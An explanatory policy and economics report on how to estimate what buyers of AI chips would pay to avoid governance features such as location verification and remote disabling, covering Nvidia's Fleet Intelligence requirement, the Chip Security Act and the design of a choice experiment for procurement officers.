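# Estimating what buyers would pay to avoid governance features on AI chips

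## AI chip governance features and the buyers who may avoid them

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as those designed by the American company Nvidia, and data centres install them by the thousand. A governance feature is a function in the chip, its firmware or its required software that lets an outside party check or limit where the chip runs or what its owner does with it. The best-known example is location verification, which checks that a chip is in an approved country. Other features meter a chip's use, tie it to a licence that expires, or let someone switch it off remotely. A governed chip is sold with a governance feature in force, and an ungoverned chip is a comparable one without it.

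Interest in these features comes mainly from export control. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. A feature that shows where a chip is would help detect smuggling, but it might also deter customers. Some buyers would pay extra for a chip without the feature. The most extra they would pay, as a percentage of the governed chip's price, is their willingness to pay (WTP) to avoid it. If a governed chip costs $30,000 and a buyer would pay up to $33,000 for an ungoverned one, that buyer's WTP is 10 per cent.

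### What each feature does and reveals

Location verification usually works by timing. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret cryptographic key that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method does not reveal the chip's exact address or expose the data on it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Whoever runs the landmark servers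 learns which chip replied, when, and roughly where it was.

A usage meter records how much work a chip does, such as operations performed, hours busy or traffic exchanged with neighbouring chips. The chip or its software reports the total to the manufacturer, a cloud company or a regulator. A regulator could use these totals to detect that someone has trained a very large model. The totals also reveal more about a business than a chip's location does. With a few months of readings, an outsider could work out how much of a data centre's capacity is in use and when its owner began a big project, without seeing the data being processed.

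An expiring licence is a signed permission to use a chip for a set period or a set amount of computing. The firmware verifies the signature and checks the limit against a clock or a counter. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new one arrives. The issuer learns little from a renewal except that a particular chip is still in use, but it gains leverage because it can slow or stop the chip by refusing to renew.

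Remote disabling, often called a "kill switch", lets an outside party stop a chip by sending it a command. The chip need not send any information back. An owner can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network, whereas a disconnected chip with an expiring licence stops working once the licence runs out. Nvidia has stated that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both would be bad ideas for GPUs. According to Transformer, timing-based location checks require neither.

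### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act in December 2026

Location verification is the feature now reaching customers, through a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as opt-in software for monitoring chip performance across customers' data centres, and released it generally in May 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the same data could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export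 controls. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free. Nvidia has given no date for the requirement to begin.

Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but their owners adopted it while it was voluntary, and many presumably wanted the monitoring. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence about the owners who declined. The new rule applies to a class of customer rather than to a type of chip. The same GPU is governed if a Malaysian neocloud owns it but not if an American one does, which may in time allow a comparison of what the two pay.

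The Chip Security Act would go further by creating a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. Its central term, "chip security mechanism", is broad. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman reads the bill as requiring only one mechanism from a list of about four, with the Commerce Department choosing which. In its May 2026 cost estimate, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) also lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities, and expects the cost to private firms to stay below the threshold in federal law for a significant mandate.

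Audits and signed attestations don't change the chip, so they are not governance features in the sense used here. The Act could therefore pass without adding governance features to any chips. That looks unlikely, because a department that follows the evidence would lean towards timing checks, the chip-based option. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that of the five kinds of method his team reviewed, only physical inspections and timing checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them.

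The deadlines are longer than in the original bill. Commerce would have one year from enactment, rather than the 180 days in the 2025 text, to require a mechanism on exported chips, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. Within the same year, it would have to write a rule requiring firms to report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they cannot confirm. An assessment of stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms would be due within two years of enactment, and Commerce could require them during the following two years. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and enhanced ones might not arrive until late 2030.

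Its route to passage is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to attach it and two other export-control measures. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) describes them as measures that committee lawmakers want in the final package, so their inclusion was still undecided on that date.

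### Why a buyer might object

Buyers have an evasion motive when they want to avoid a feature because it would expose or stop a use, resale or location that the rules forbid. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. A buyer in that trade would pay extra for chips that cannot report their location, and the premium might be as high as the whole profit on the resale.

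Buyers with a privacy motive want to avoid revealing lawful but confidential information about workloads, customers or facilities. For example, a competitor could learn from a pharmaceutical company's chip usage records when a drug search programme had moved into its expensive phase. Tenants of cloud companies have a similar worry, because the provider installs the tool on the hardware that runs the tenant's work. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German guide to the Fleet Intelligence requirement, covers the data the service collects and the points that tenants should settle with their provider.

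Some privacy objections are really about security. Timing checks would rely on the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the chip that guards data and proves the chip's identity. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique from a Washington think tank, argues that opening a network path to this environment would give attackers a way in, and that they could also target the landmark servers. It is debatable whether a well-designed check would weaken security that much, but buyers' belief that it would is enough to affect demand.

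Buyers with a sovereignty motive do not want a foreign company or government to be able to watch, restrict or disable their hardware. A Gulf health ministry that runs hospital systems on American chips may refuse equipment that Washington could order a supplier to shut down, even if the ministry has nothing to hide and no commercial secrets. Assurances about confidentiality would do little to persuade such a buyer, because it objects to foreign control. Chinese authorities have raised similar questions about Nvidia's chips.

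Many other objections are practical. A false alarm or a failed licence renewal can halt a cluster that earns money by the hour. Someone has to install the software, test it and keep it working with everything else in the data centre. Air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, cannot respond to a landmark server. R Street also points out that attackers could flood the servers with traffic or tamper with network delays, and an honest customer might then have to explain why a chip seemed to have moved. Buyers with these objections would want compensation for the inconvenience, and better engineering would reduce the amount.

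A buyer can have several of these objections at once. Buyers with different objections can also look the same to an outsider. For example, both pharmaceutical companies above would ask for ungoverned chips and cite confidential research.

### Who leaves, and what follows

Average WTP is not enough to determine whether a feature is worth having, because that also depends on which buyers would pay to avoid it. Suppose a seller has 1,000 customers, 50 of them evaders and 950 lawful, and 50 customers switch to ungoverned chips when a feature is introduced. If 40 evaders and 10 lawful buyers switch, the feature reaches only a fifth of the evaders, and the seller loses about 1 per cent of its lawful customers. If 5 evaders and 45 lawful buyers switch, the feature still reaches nine-tenths of the evaders, but the seller loses nearly 5 per cent of its lawful customers, all of whom would have passed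 the check. The number of switchers is the same in both cases, and the premium they pay might be too.

The first case is adverse selection, in which the buyers a feature is meant to catch tend to be the ones who avoid it. There is good reason to expect some of this, because a smuggler's whole business depends on escaping the check, while a lawful buyer's seldom does. The feature can still be useful. Location checks force smugglers to spend money getting around them, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, and that deters some smuggling, though no one can know how much. Enforcers can also look more closely at anyone who pays a lot for hardware without a feature. In the second case, sellers and their lawful customers bear the cost, and the lost trade does nothing for enforcement.

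Buyers willing to pay a lot to avoid governance features can do so only if comparable chips without them are available, whether as older stock, on the second-hand market or from a rival manufacturer. Transformer judged Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, to be far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. If that gap closes, sales will start to reflect an aversion to governance features that is now hidden.

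### Rival claims about demand

Chip sellers predict that governance features would reduce trust and therefore trade. According to Transformer, Nvidia treats worries about tracking and backdoors as one problem, a lack of trust among overseas customers that could reduce its market share. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, joined other industry groups in a letter asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. In March 2026 it called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". These objections concern cost and engineering. The claim that sellers would lose customers depends on a further argument about how foreign governments would react. Neither the objections nor that argument includes a count of buyers who would leave. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center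 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), leaves the effect on global trust as a question.

The engineering objection has weakened. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that the company could do what the bill asks. Foster has an interest in the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia has since decided to require a location tool of some of its own foreign customers, which suggests it does not believe that any such tool would drive large numbers of them away. Nvidia made the decision under heavy political pressure, so it shows at most that the company thought the commercial risk smaller than the risk of doing nothing. Sellers' public statements can also change quickly. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said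 there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told senators that computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled.

Sellers have a further reason to oppose the features, because they earn money from chips that are later smuggled. A manufacturer's forecast of lost sales may therefore include sales that the features are meant to prevent, and readers would need to know what share comes from evaders before treating the total as a cost.

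Supporters of the bill expect sales to rise. In its findings, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling may allow more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. Location-technology firms also argued, in a June 2026 letter that NBC reported, that sales would rise. The argument is that, with verification in place, Washington would approve exports that it now delays or refuses. Total sales could then go up even if every foreign customer were willing to pay 5 per cent to avoid the feature, provided enough new customers gained access. Both sides' forecasts can thus be right about their own part of the market, and a WTP estimate tests only the sellers' part.

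The evidence for the supporters' claim is no firmer, since the bill uses the word "may" and does not commit any administration to looser controls. In response to buyers' fears, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says that location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That addresses part of the privacy motive but does little for a foreign ministry that objects to an American company holding the data. Some supporters also have a commercial interest in the bill. A mandate would enlarge the market for GeoComply, a location-verification firm that markets its services for export control, whatever its effect on Nvidia's market. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* presents the bill as the remedy for smuggling through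 third countries.

The direct costs look small compared with the sums in dispute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that rolling out the firmware update would cost under $1 million, according to Transformer. It also estimates that 100 to 500 landmark servers would be needed at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A 1 per cent loss on $1 billion of chip sales would be $10 million, so the commercial case for or against the features depends largely on how buyers respond. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of what buyers would pay to avoid a governance feature on an AI chip.

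## Defining the quantity to be estimated

A finding that buyers would pay "10 per cent" to avoid a governance feature is hard to use unless the study specifies what the buyers were comparing, what the figure is a percentage of, what the buyers already owned, and whether the figure describes the average buyer or another buyer. Two careful studies that make different choices on these points can report very different numbers for the same buyers.

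### The comparison

The study should compare a chip with the feature to the same chip without it, with performance, delivery date, warranty and legal status held equal. Real offers seldom match this closely. A grey-market dealer in ungoverned chips usually gives no manufacturer's warranty, so a buyer who would pay 10 per cent more to avoid the feature might pay nothing extra for an ungoverned chip without a warranty. A governed chip may arrive months earlier if export officials approve it faster, which matters a lot to a company with an empty data centre. And if buying the ungoverned chip is illegal, a buyer will subtract the expected penalty from any offer, so the study will understate the aversion to the feature itself.

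This comparison leaves out some effects that matter for policy, such as the wider access to chips that supporters of the Chip Security Act expect buyers to gain. An analyst should estimate that gain separately and add it afterwards. The analyst should also treat rival products separately. A buyer choosing between a governed Nvidia chip and an ungoverned Huawei chip is also comparing speed, software and supplier, so that choice does not isolate the WTP for avoiding the feature.

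The comparison includes the feature's side effects. If a usage meter slows the chip by 1 per cent, the slowdown is part of what the buyer would pay to avoid. The description of the feature must also specify who receives the data, how long they keep it and what happens when a check fails. Respondents who hear only "location verification" may picture anything from a country check to a kill switch, and their average answer would then not apply to any particular product.

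### The unit

WTP is usually expressed as a percentage of the purchase price, in dollars per chip, or in dollars per chip-hour. Chip-hours suit cloud companies, which earn revenue by the hour. For example, a buyer with a WTP of 10 per cent would pay $3,000 on a $30,000 chip. If the chip lasts four years and is busy 80 per cent of the time, it runs for 4 × 8,760 × 0.8 = 28,032 hours, and the WTP is 10.7 cents per chip-hour. But a buyer who pays the $3,000 up front gives up the return on that money, so at a 10 per cent annual cost of capital, the equivalent hourly charge is about 13.5 cents.

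Percentages can mislead when the base changes. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the rent of Nvidia's H100 chip at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. If the chip in the example rented at those rates, 10.7 cents would be 3.9 or 3.0 per cent of the rent. The percentage is smaller than before because rent also pays for electricity, buildings, staff and profit, although the buyer's attitude is the same. Rents also change quickly, so a percentage of rent needs a date. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the implied rent of the newer B200 rose by 4.7 per cent in the last week of November.

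The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The economic consultancy NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* found that customers place a higher value on avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but that the value per megawatt-hour was lower in winter because they use more electricity then. The same reversal can happen with chips. A cloud company that would pay $3,000 per chip and runs each one for 28,032 hours has a WTP of 10.7 cents an hour. A university that would pay $2,000 per chip but runs each one for 12,000 hours has a WTP of 16.7 cents an hour.

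Order size also matters, because some costs are incurred once for the whole site. A $200,000 security review adds $2,000 per chip to an order of 100 chips and $20 per chip to an order of 10,000. The safest practice is to record dollars per chip together with the chip's price, expected life, hours of use and order size, so a reader can convert the result to other units.

### What the buyer already has

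WTP applies to a buyer who has a governed chip, or is about to get one, and would pay to remove the feature. Willingness to accept (WTA) applies to a buyer who has an ungoverned chip, or expects one, and would need a discount or payment to accept the feature. Standard economic theory predicts that the two amounts will be close unless the sum is large relative to the buyer's means, but experiments with consumers have found large gaps, including some of the largest for privacy.

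In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave real gift cards to women shopping at a mall near Pittsburgh. Each shopper could leave with a $10 card that kept her purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked them to her name. Of those first given the anonymous card, 52.1 per cent kept it, while only 9.7 per cent of those first given the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. So about half or about a tenth of shoppers seemed to think anonymity was worth $2, depending on which card they received first. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to give access to it.

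A sixteenfold gap is probably too large for chips. Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled earlier studies and found smaller gaps for ordinary private goods than for public and non-market goods. Gaps were also smaller when people had experience of valuing the good in real markets, and when the method made it in their interest to answer truthfully. A later meta-analysis, *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*, found that WTA was 1.86 times WTP, or 1.70 times after adjusting for age, sex and income, though the result depended considerably on how answers of zero were treated. Procurement officers regularly buy hardware, which should narrow the gap. But freedom from foreign control isn't traded in an ordinary market, so the gap could be wide for that part of the valuation. None of these studies concerns organisations buying data-centre hardware.

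*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to measure WTP directly, even though measuring WTA and dividing by two would be more convenient. The study measured both quantities for the same people, using lottery tickets and real money in surveys of 4,000 American adults. The two were uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated, so knowing what someone would accept gave almost no information about what that person would pay. A fixed ratio might get the average right and still rank buyers in the wrong order, which would defeat the purpose of a study meant to identify who would switch.

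The study should therefore take as its starting point the situation buyers will face under the policy. If Nvidia applied its Fleet Intelligence requirement to clusters that foreign neoclouds already run, the owners would be giving something up, and WTA would be the relevant quantity. If every new chip came with location verification and a buyer could pay for an exempt version, the relevant quantity would be WTP. A buyer ordering new chips after years of buying ungoverned ones falls between these cases, because it may still regard the feature as a loss. Organisations can also have solid reasons for a gap between WTA and WTP. For example, a company with a running cluster may have promised its tenants that no outside software would be installed, and breaking that promise costs money. Acquisti and colleagues point out that conjoint studies of privacy had not distinguished WTP from WTA, so a choice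 experiment on chips needs to tell respondents what to assume they already own.

### Average, distribution and marginal buyer

Suppose ten buyers each want one chip, and their WTPs to avoid a feature are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 per cent. The mean is 10 per cent, although eight of the ten would pay less than that. Without the last buyer, the mean falls to 4.4 per cent.

Suppose the market contains only three ungoverned chips. The buyers willing to pay premiums of 60, 20 and 8 per cent get them, and the premium settles between 5 and 8 per cent, which is high enough to put off the fourth buyer and low enough to keep the third. The third is the marginal buyer, who would drop out if the premium rose much further. With six ungoverned chips the premium would fall to between 1 and 2 per cent, and with a single chip it could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. The buyers' preferences are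 identical in all three cases. A market premium therefore depends on supply as well as on aversion, and it does not directly measure how strongly the keenest buyers feel.

Data on real valuations have the same lopsided shape. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to share various kinds of personal data. In 18.3 per cent of answers, the user refused to share at any price. No mean exists if those answers count as infinite, so the researchers had to choose a ceiling. When they capped values at $100, the mean was about $64, and a higher cap would have raised it. The share of refusals also varied with the price list, from 21.2 per cent of answers when it ran from $0 to $50 to 15.5 per cent when it ran from $50 to $100. Lin and Strulov-Shlain report most of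 their results as curves showing what share of people would sell at each price, which doesn't require a ceiling.

The right figure depends on the decision it will inform. A regulator adding up the burden on lawful buyers needs their mean WTP, weighted by the number of chips each buys, so that a cloud company with 20,000 chips counts for more than a ministry with 200. Whether to include evaders in that total is a value judgment, and most governments would not count a smuggler's lost profit as a social cost. A seller considering charging extra for an ungoverned version needs the distribution of WTP, which also determines who switches. An enforcement agency may care most about the marginal buyer's WTP, because it sets the reward for bringing one more ungoverned chip to market.

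### A buyer's total as a sum of motives

A buyer's total aversion to a feature can be written as

W = pL + C + S + B

where W is the most the buyer would pay to avoid the feature, in dollars per chip over the chip's working life. The terms are as follows:

- p is the increase in the probability of detection that the feature causes, counting a blocked use as detected. L is the buyer's loss if that happens, including the chip, any fine and the forgone profit. Their product, pL, is the evasion motive.
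- C is the cost of disclosure, the privacy motive.
- S is the expected cost of foreign interference, the sovereignty motive. It equals q, the probability that a foreign company or government restricts or disables the chip, times K, the cost to the buyer if it does.
- B is the operating burden of installation, maintenance and false alarms. It can be negative, because some owners find monitoring software useful.

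Two invented buyers, a reseller who plans to smuggle chips and a foreign health ministry, can arrive at the same total by different routes.

| Term | Reseller | Health ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, pL | 0.10 × $28,000 = $2,800 | $0 |
| Privacy, C | $0 | $300 |
| Sovereignty, S | $0 | 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500 |
| Operating burden, B | $200 | $200 |
| Total, W | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The ministry and the reseller each have a WTP of $3,000, or 10 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip. If the designers made it impossible for anyone abroad to disable the chip, the ministry's WTP would drop to $500, while the reseller's would stay the same. If prosecutors instead doubled what the reseller would lose if caught, its WTP would rise to $5,800, but the ministry's would not change. Study designs that vary one motive at a time rely on differences like these.

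The sum is a simplification because it assumes buyers care only about expected cost. A ministry responsible for hospitals may pay far more than qK to rule out a shutdown. The terms can also interact. A foreign government that learns from usage records what a laboratory is working on may become more likely to cut it off. Disclosure then raises q, and the combined cost exceeds the sum of the two separate costs.

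### What choices reveal when buyers know someone is watching

Even if the observed total of $3,000 were exactly right, it would give one equation with four unknowns, so any split that adds up to $3,000 would fit. Observing the same choice a thousand times would make the total more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the split.

A more basic difficulty arises when buyers care about what their choices reveal. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) models a person who chooses items from menus while being observed. From each choice, the observer infers that the person prefers the chosen item to everything else on the menu. The person knows this and cares about both the item and the inference. The model assumes that these preferences satisfy monotonicity and separability. Monotonicity means that, for a given item, the person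 always prefers to reveal less. Separability means that the person has a stable ranking of the items, which holds whenever the information revealed is the same.

Assumptions like these put tight limits on behaviour in most of economics, but Cummings and colleagues prove that here any set of choices is compatible with any underlying ranking of the items. Picking item x reveals a preference for x over the rest of the menu, while picking y reveals a preference for y over the rest. Neither disclosure contains the other, so monotonicity does not settle which is worse. An analyst can therefore always suppose that the item the person passed over would have revealed something more uncomfortable. The result still holds if the person believes the observer knows about the concern for privacy and is trying to allow for it.

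A ministry that buys governed chips when ungoverned ones are available at the same price may still mind the feature a great deal. It may fear that asking for ungoverned hardware would invite an investigation, so its choice doesn't show that it is indifferent. The theorem concerns this kind of privacy, which is about what the purchase discloses about the buyer, whereas C in the sum above is the cost of what the chip discloses once it is running. An evader has both worries, and probably worries more than an honest buyer does about what the purchase discloses.

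The theorem shows that little follows from choices and weak assumptions alone, but some explanations are still more believable than others. If a buyer repeatedly pays $3,000 to avoid a feature, the simplest explanation is that the buyer dislikes it, and an explanation based entirely on appearances would need some support. That judgement relies on outside knowledge about buyers, so researchers should state it as an assumption.

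Cummings and colleagues also show that a stronger assumption rules out some behaviour. In their additive model, a person who chooses x gets its value, u(x), minus a penalty, v(x,y), for each item y passed over. This penalty for revealing a preference for x over y is the same on every menu. A buyer might pick a governed chip over an ungoverned one, but switch to the ungoverned one when a third chip joins the menu. The additive model can explain the switch only if revealing a preference for the governed chip over the third chip carries a larger penalty than revealing a preference for the ungoverned chip over the third. With a fourth product, a buyer could make three such switches that form a circle, so that each penalty would have to be larger than the next and the last larger than the first. No numbers satisfy these conditions, so the choices would refute the model.

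Splitting a buyer's total into motives depends on the same kind of assumption. If C stays fixed when a study changes who can disable the chip, the change in W measures the change in S. If the buyer also trusts the new controller more with data, C falls too, and the study wrongly attributes part of the privacy motive to sovereignty. The split relies on additivity, so a study that reports a split should also test whether the effect of changing two things together equals the sum of the effects of changing each separately.

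### Where evasion and sovereignty overlap

A state may reject a foreign veto over its chips because it wants to use them in ways the veto forbids. The health ministry's sovereignty term of $2,500 per chip came from a 5 per cent chance that Washington would disable its chips, at a cost of $50,000 each. Suppose that 3 of those 5 percentage points reflect the risk of being cut off in a diplomatic quarrel while obeying every rule, and the other 2 reflect the risk of being cut off because the defence ministry plans to borrow the chips for weapons research that the export licence prohibits. Then $1,500 of the $2,500 is sovereignty and $1,000 is evasion, even though officials would describe all of it as independence and might believe it.

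Uses that are lawful now but may later be banned are harder to classify. The United States has tightened its chip rules before, and a government might pay to keep open a use that no rule yet forbids. Under the definitions used here, that payment counts as sovereignty at purchase, but would count as evasion if the use were later banned and continued anyway. An American enforcement official and a foreign minister would probably disagree about which label is fair, and more data would not settle whose rules should bind the buyer. A study can at least state which country's rules it applies and as of what date, and report the value of keeping future uses open separately.

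In some cases the two motives cannot be separated. When a Chinese state laboratory buys chips that the United States bars from China, its directors may sincerely object to American control, and might refuse a location check even if the chips were legal. But any check that works would also reveal that the chips are in China, so what they would pay to avoid it always includes the value of not being caught.

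## Designing a choice experiment for procurement officers

A choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between products whose features and prices the researcher varies at random. Market researchers also call it choice-based conjoint analysis. A procurement officer might see two AI chips, a cheaper one that reports its location and a more expensive one that doesn't, and choose one of them or neither. The researcher estimates what officers would pay to avoid the feature from how their choices change with price, rather than asking them for a figure.

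The closest precedent among organisational buyers is a study of supplier oversight. In *Purchasing Managers' Willingness to Pay for Attributes that Constitute Sustainability*, Goebel, Reuter and colleagues (2018) asked 59 purchasing managers in Germany to choose between suppliers that offered different proof of meeting the United Nations Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. On average, the managers would pay 2.59 per cent more for a supplier that accepted outside audits and unannounced visits than for one that only signed a contract clause. A chip buyer would instead be paying to avoid being overseen, but the steps of the study carry over almost unchanged.

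### Choosing the respondents

The sample should come from the buyers that the policy would cover. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, so a study of it should exclude American universities. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, measured the effect of using the wrong population in a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Weighting the respondents to resemble all adults, rather than adults who use AI, moved four key estimates by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Changing the details of the weights while keeping the right population moved them by less than 2 points.

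A broad policy would affect cloud companies, AI developers, universities, ministries and resellers. Cloud companies have to consider their tenants' objections as well as their own. Resellers don't keep the chips, so their answers are forecasts of what the next buyer will pay. The sample should also include firms that already run monitoring software and firms that declined it. The German economic research institute ZEW (2024) found that manufacturers that already provide data to other firms differ sharply in their assessments from those that do not.

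A few firms buy most AI chips, so an ordinary random sample of buyers would be misleading. Suppose that 10 large buyers take 70 per cent of the chips and would pay 2 per cent more to avoid a feature, while 190 small buyers take the other 30 per cent and would pay 10 per cent more. Counting each buyer once gives a mean of 9.6 per cent. Weighting by chips gives 4.4 per cent, which is the better guide to the total burden. But each large buyer then carries 7 per cent of the weight, so the 200 responses are only about as precise as 20 equally weighted ones. The researcher should therefore approach every large buyer and sample only the small ones. If two of the ten large buyers refuse, 14 per cent of the market is missing, and extra interviews with small buyers such as universities won't replace it.

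Many procurement officers are likely to decline to take part. When Goebel and colleagues wrote to 286 purchasing professionals who had attended training courses and then telephoned them, about one in five took part.

Even a willing officer seldom decides alone, because security, legal and finance staff share the decision. Asking for "the decision-maker" can still bring in people with very different jobs. *Cybersecurity Issues and Practices in a Cloud Context* (2021) drew on 289 people with authority over technology purchases at small and medium-sized Australian businesses. Chief information officers made up 14.5 per cent of them, IT managers 9.7 per cent and chief security officers 3.8 per cent. These groups may well value a security feature differently. Goebel and colleagues found differences even among managers in the same department of one firm, with some in the group that would pay a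 premium and others in the group that would pay almost nothing.

If an organisation's lawyers refuse any chip that an outsider can disable, the procurement officer's own willingness to pay of 5 per cent is a poor guide to what the organisation will do. One remedy is to ask at the start who can veto a purchase and which features would trigger a veto. In some organisations, the researcher could also have procurement, security, legal and finance staff answer the same questions separately and then together. Comparing their answers would show whether the joint choice is closer to that of the average member or the strictest one.

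### Attributes and believable levels

An attribute is a characteristic that varies between the products on offer, and its levels are the values it can take. The survey platform in *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) allows at most six attributes with two to four levels each, because respondent fatigue rises sharply beyond six. A chip study can just fit within that limit.

| Attribute | Possible levels |
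|---|---|
| Price | $40,000 per chip, or 5, 10 or 20 per cent more |
| Performance | Same as the buyer's best current chip, or 15 or 30 per cent faster |
| Delivery | In 1, 4 or 9 months |
| Support | None, standard warranty, or on-site engineers |
| Location reporting | None, or a daily check that the chip is in an approved country |
| Remote disabling | None, or the manufacturer can stop the chip if the US government orders it |

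The ordinary attributes make the choice realistic and keep the governance features from standing out. Support is on the list because Anandasivam, Best and See (2010) found that it was a major influence on the choice of cloud infrastructure, along with price and operating system. Everything outside the table stays fixed. Respondents should be told that both chips come from the same manufacturer and are legal to buy, how many chips the order covers, and what hardware they already own in the scenario.

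Researchers should conduct interviews before setting the experiment's attribute levels. Goebel and colleagues first spoke to four purchasing specialists, who helped them choose a realistic order value of €800,000. They then asked 18 managers directly what premium they would pay. Most said between 0 and 2 per cent and a few said about 5 per cent, so the main study used premiums of 0, 1, 2 and 5 per cent.

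If a choice experiment tests too narrow a price range, it can fail to measure how much buyers would pay for a feature. Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Security Update Labels*, ran a choice experiment with 1,466 German consumers on internet-connected home cameras and weather stations. For cameras, going from no guaranteed security updates to two years of them raised the average score by 126 points, while cutting the price from €160 to €100 raised it by 81. The guarantee was therefore worth more than the full €60 range, but the experiment can't show how much more. If early interviews suggest that some chip buyers would pay 40 per cent more to avoid remote disabling, the survey needs to include a premium that high.

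Morgner and colleagues also show how to choose and explain attributes. They asked 30 people how important each of 18 attributes was and how much products differed on it, then multiplied the two ratings. They dropped solar panels from the weather-station study because the panels overlapped with battery life. An eight-person focus group helped word the unfamiliar update guarantees, and a short quiz in the main survey caught misunderstandings. A chip survey needs a similar quiz to make sure all the officers are judging the same feature.

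AI tools, including one on Brauner's platform, can now suggest attributes and levels in seconds, but Brauner argues that researchers must still base their selection on theory and knowledge of the field. A suggested list could easily look plausible and still leave out something that matters to procurement officers, such as delivery dates.

### Randomising, allowing refusal and piloting

The levels in the table make 432 possible chips and more than 93,000 possible pairs, so each officer sees only a small selection. Software can choose a set in which the attributes vary almost independently, so that their effects can be estimated separately even if the attributes come bundled in real offers.

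Some combinations of attributes make no sense, so Morgner and colleagues did not show products that came without updates but with a promise to deliver them within 30 days. The researcher should still exclude as few combinations as possible. If every chip with remote disabling also had location reporting, the researcher could estimate what buyers would pay to avoid both features together, but not to avoid remote disabling alone. Shuffling the order of the attributes between respondents also helps, because order affects choices.

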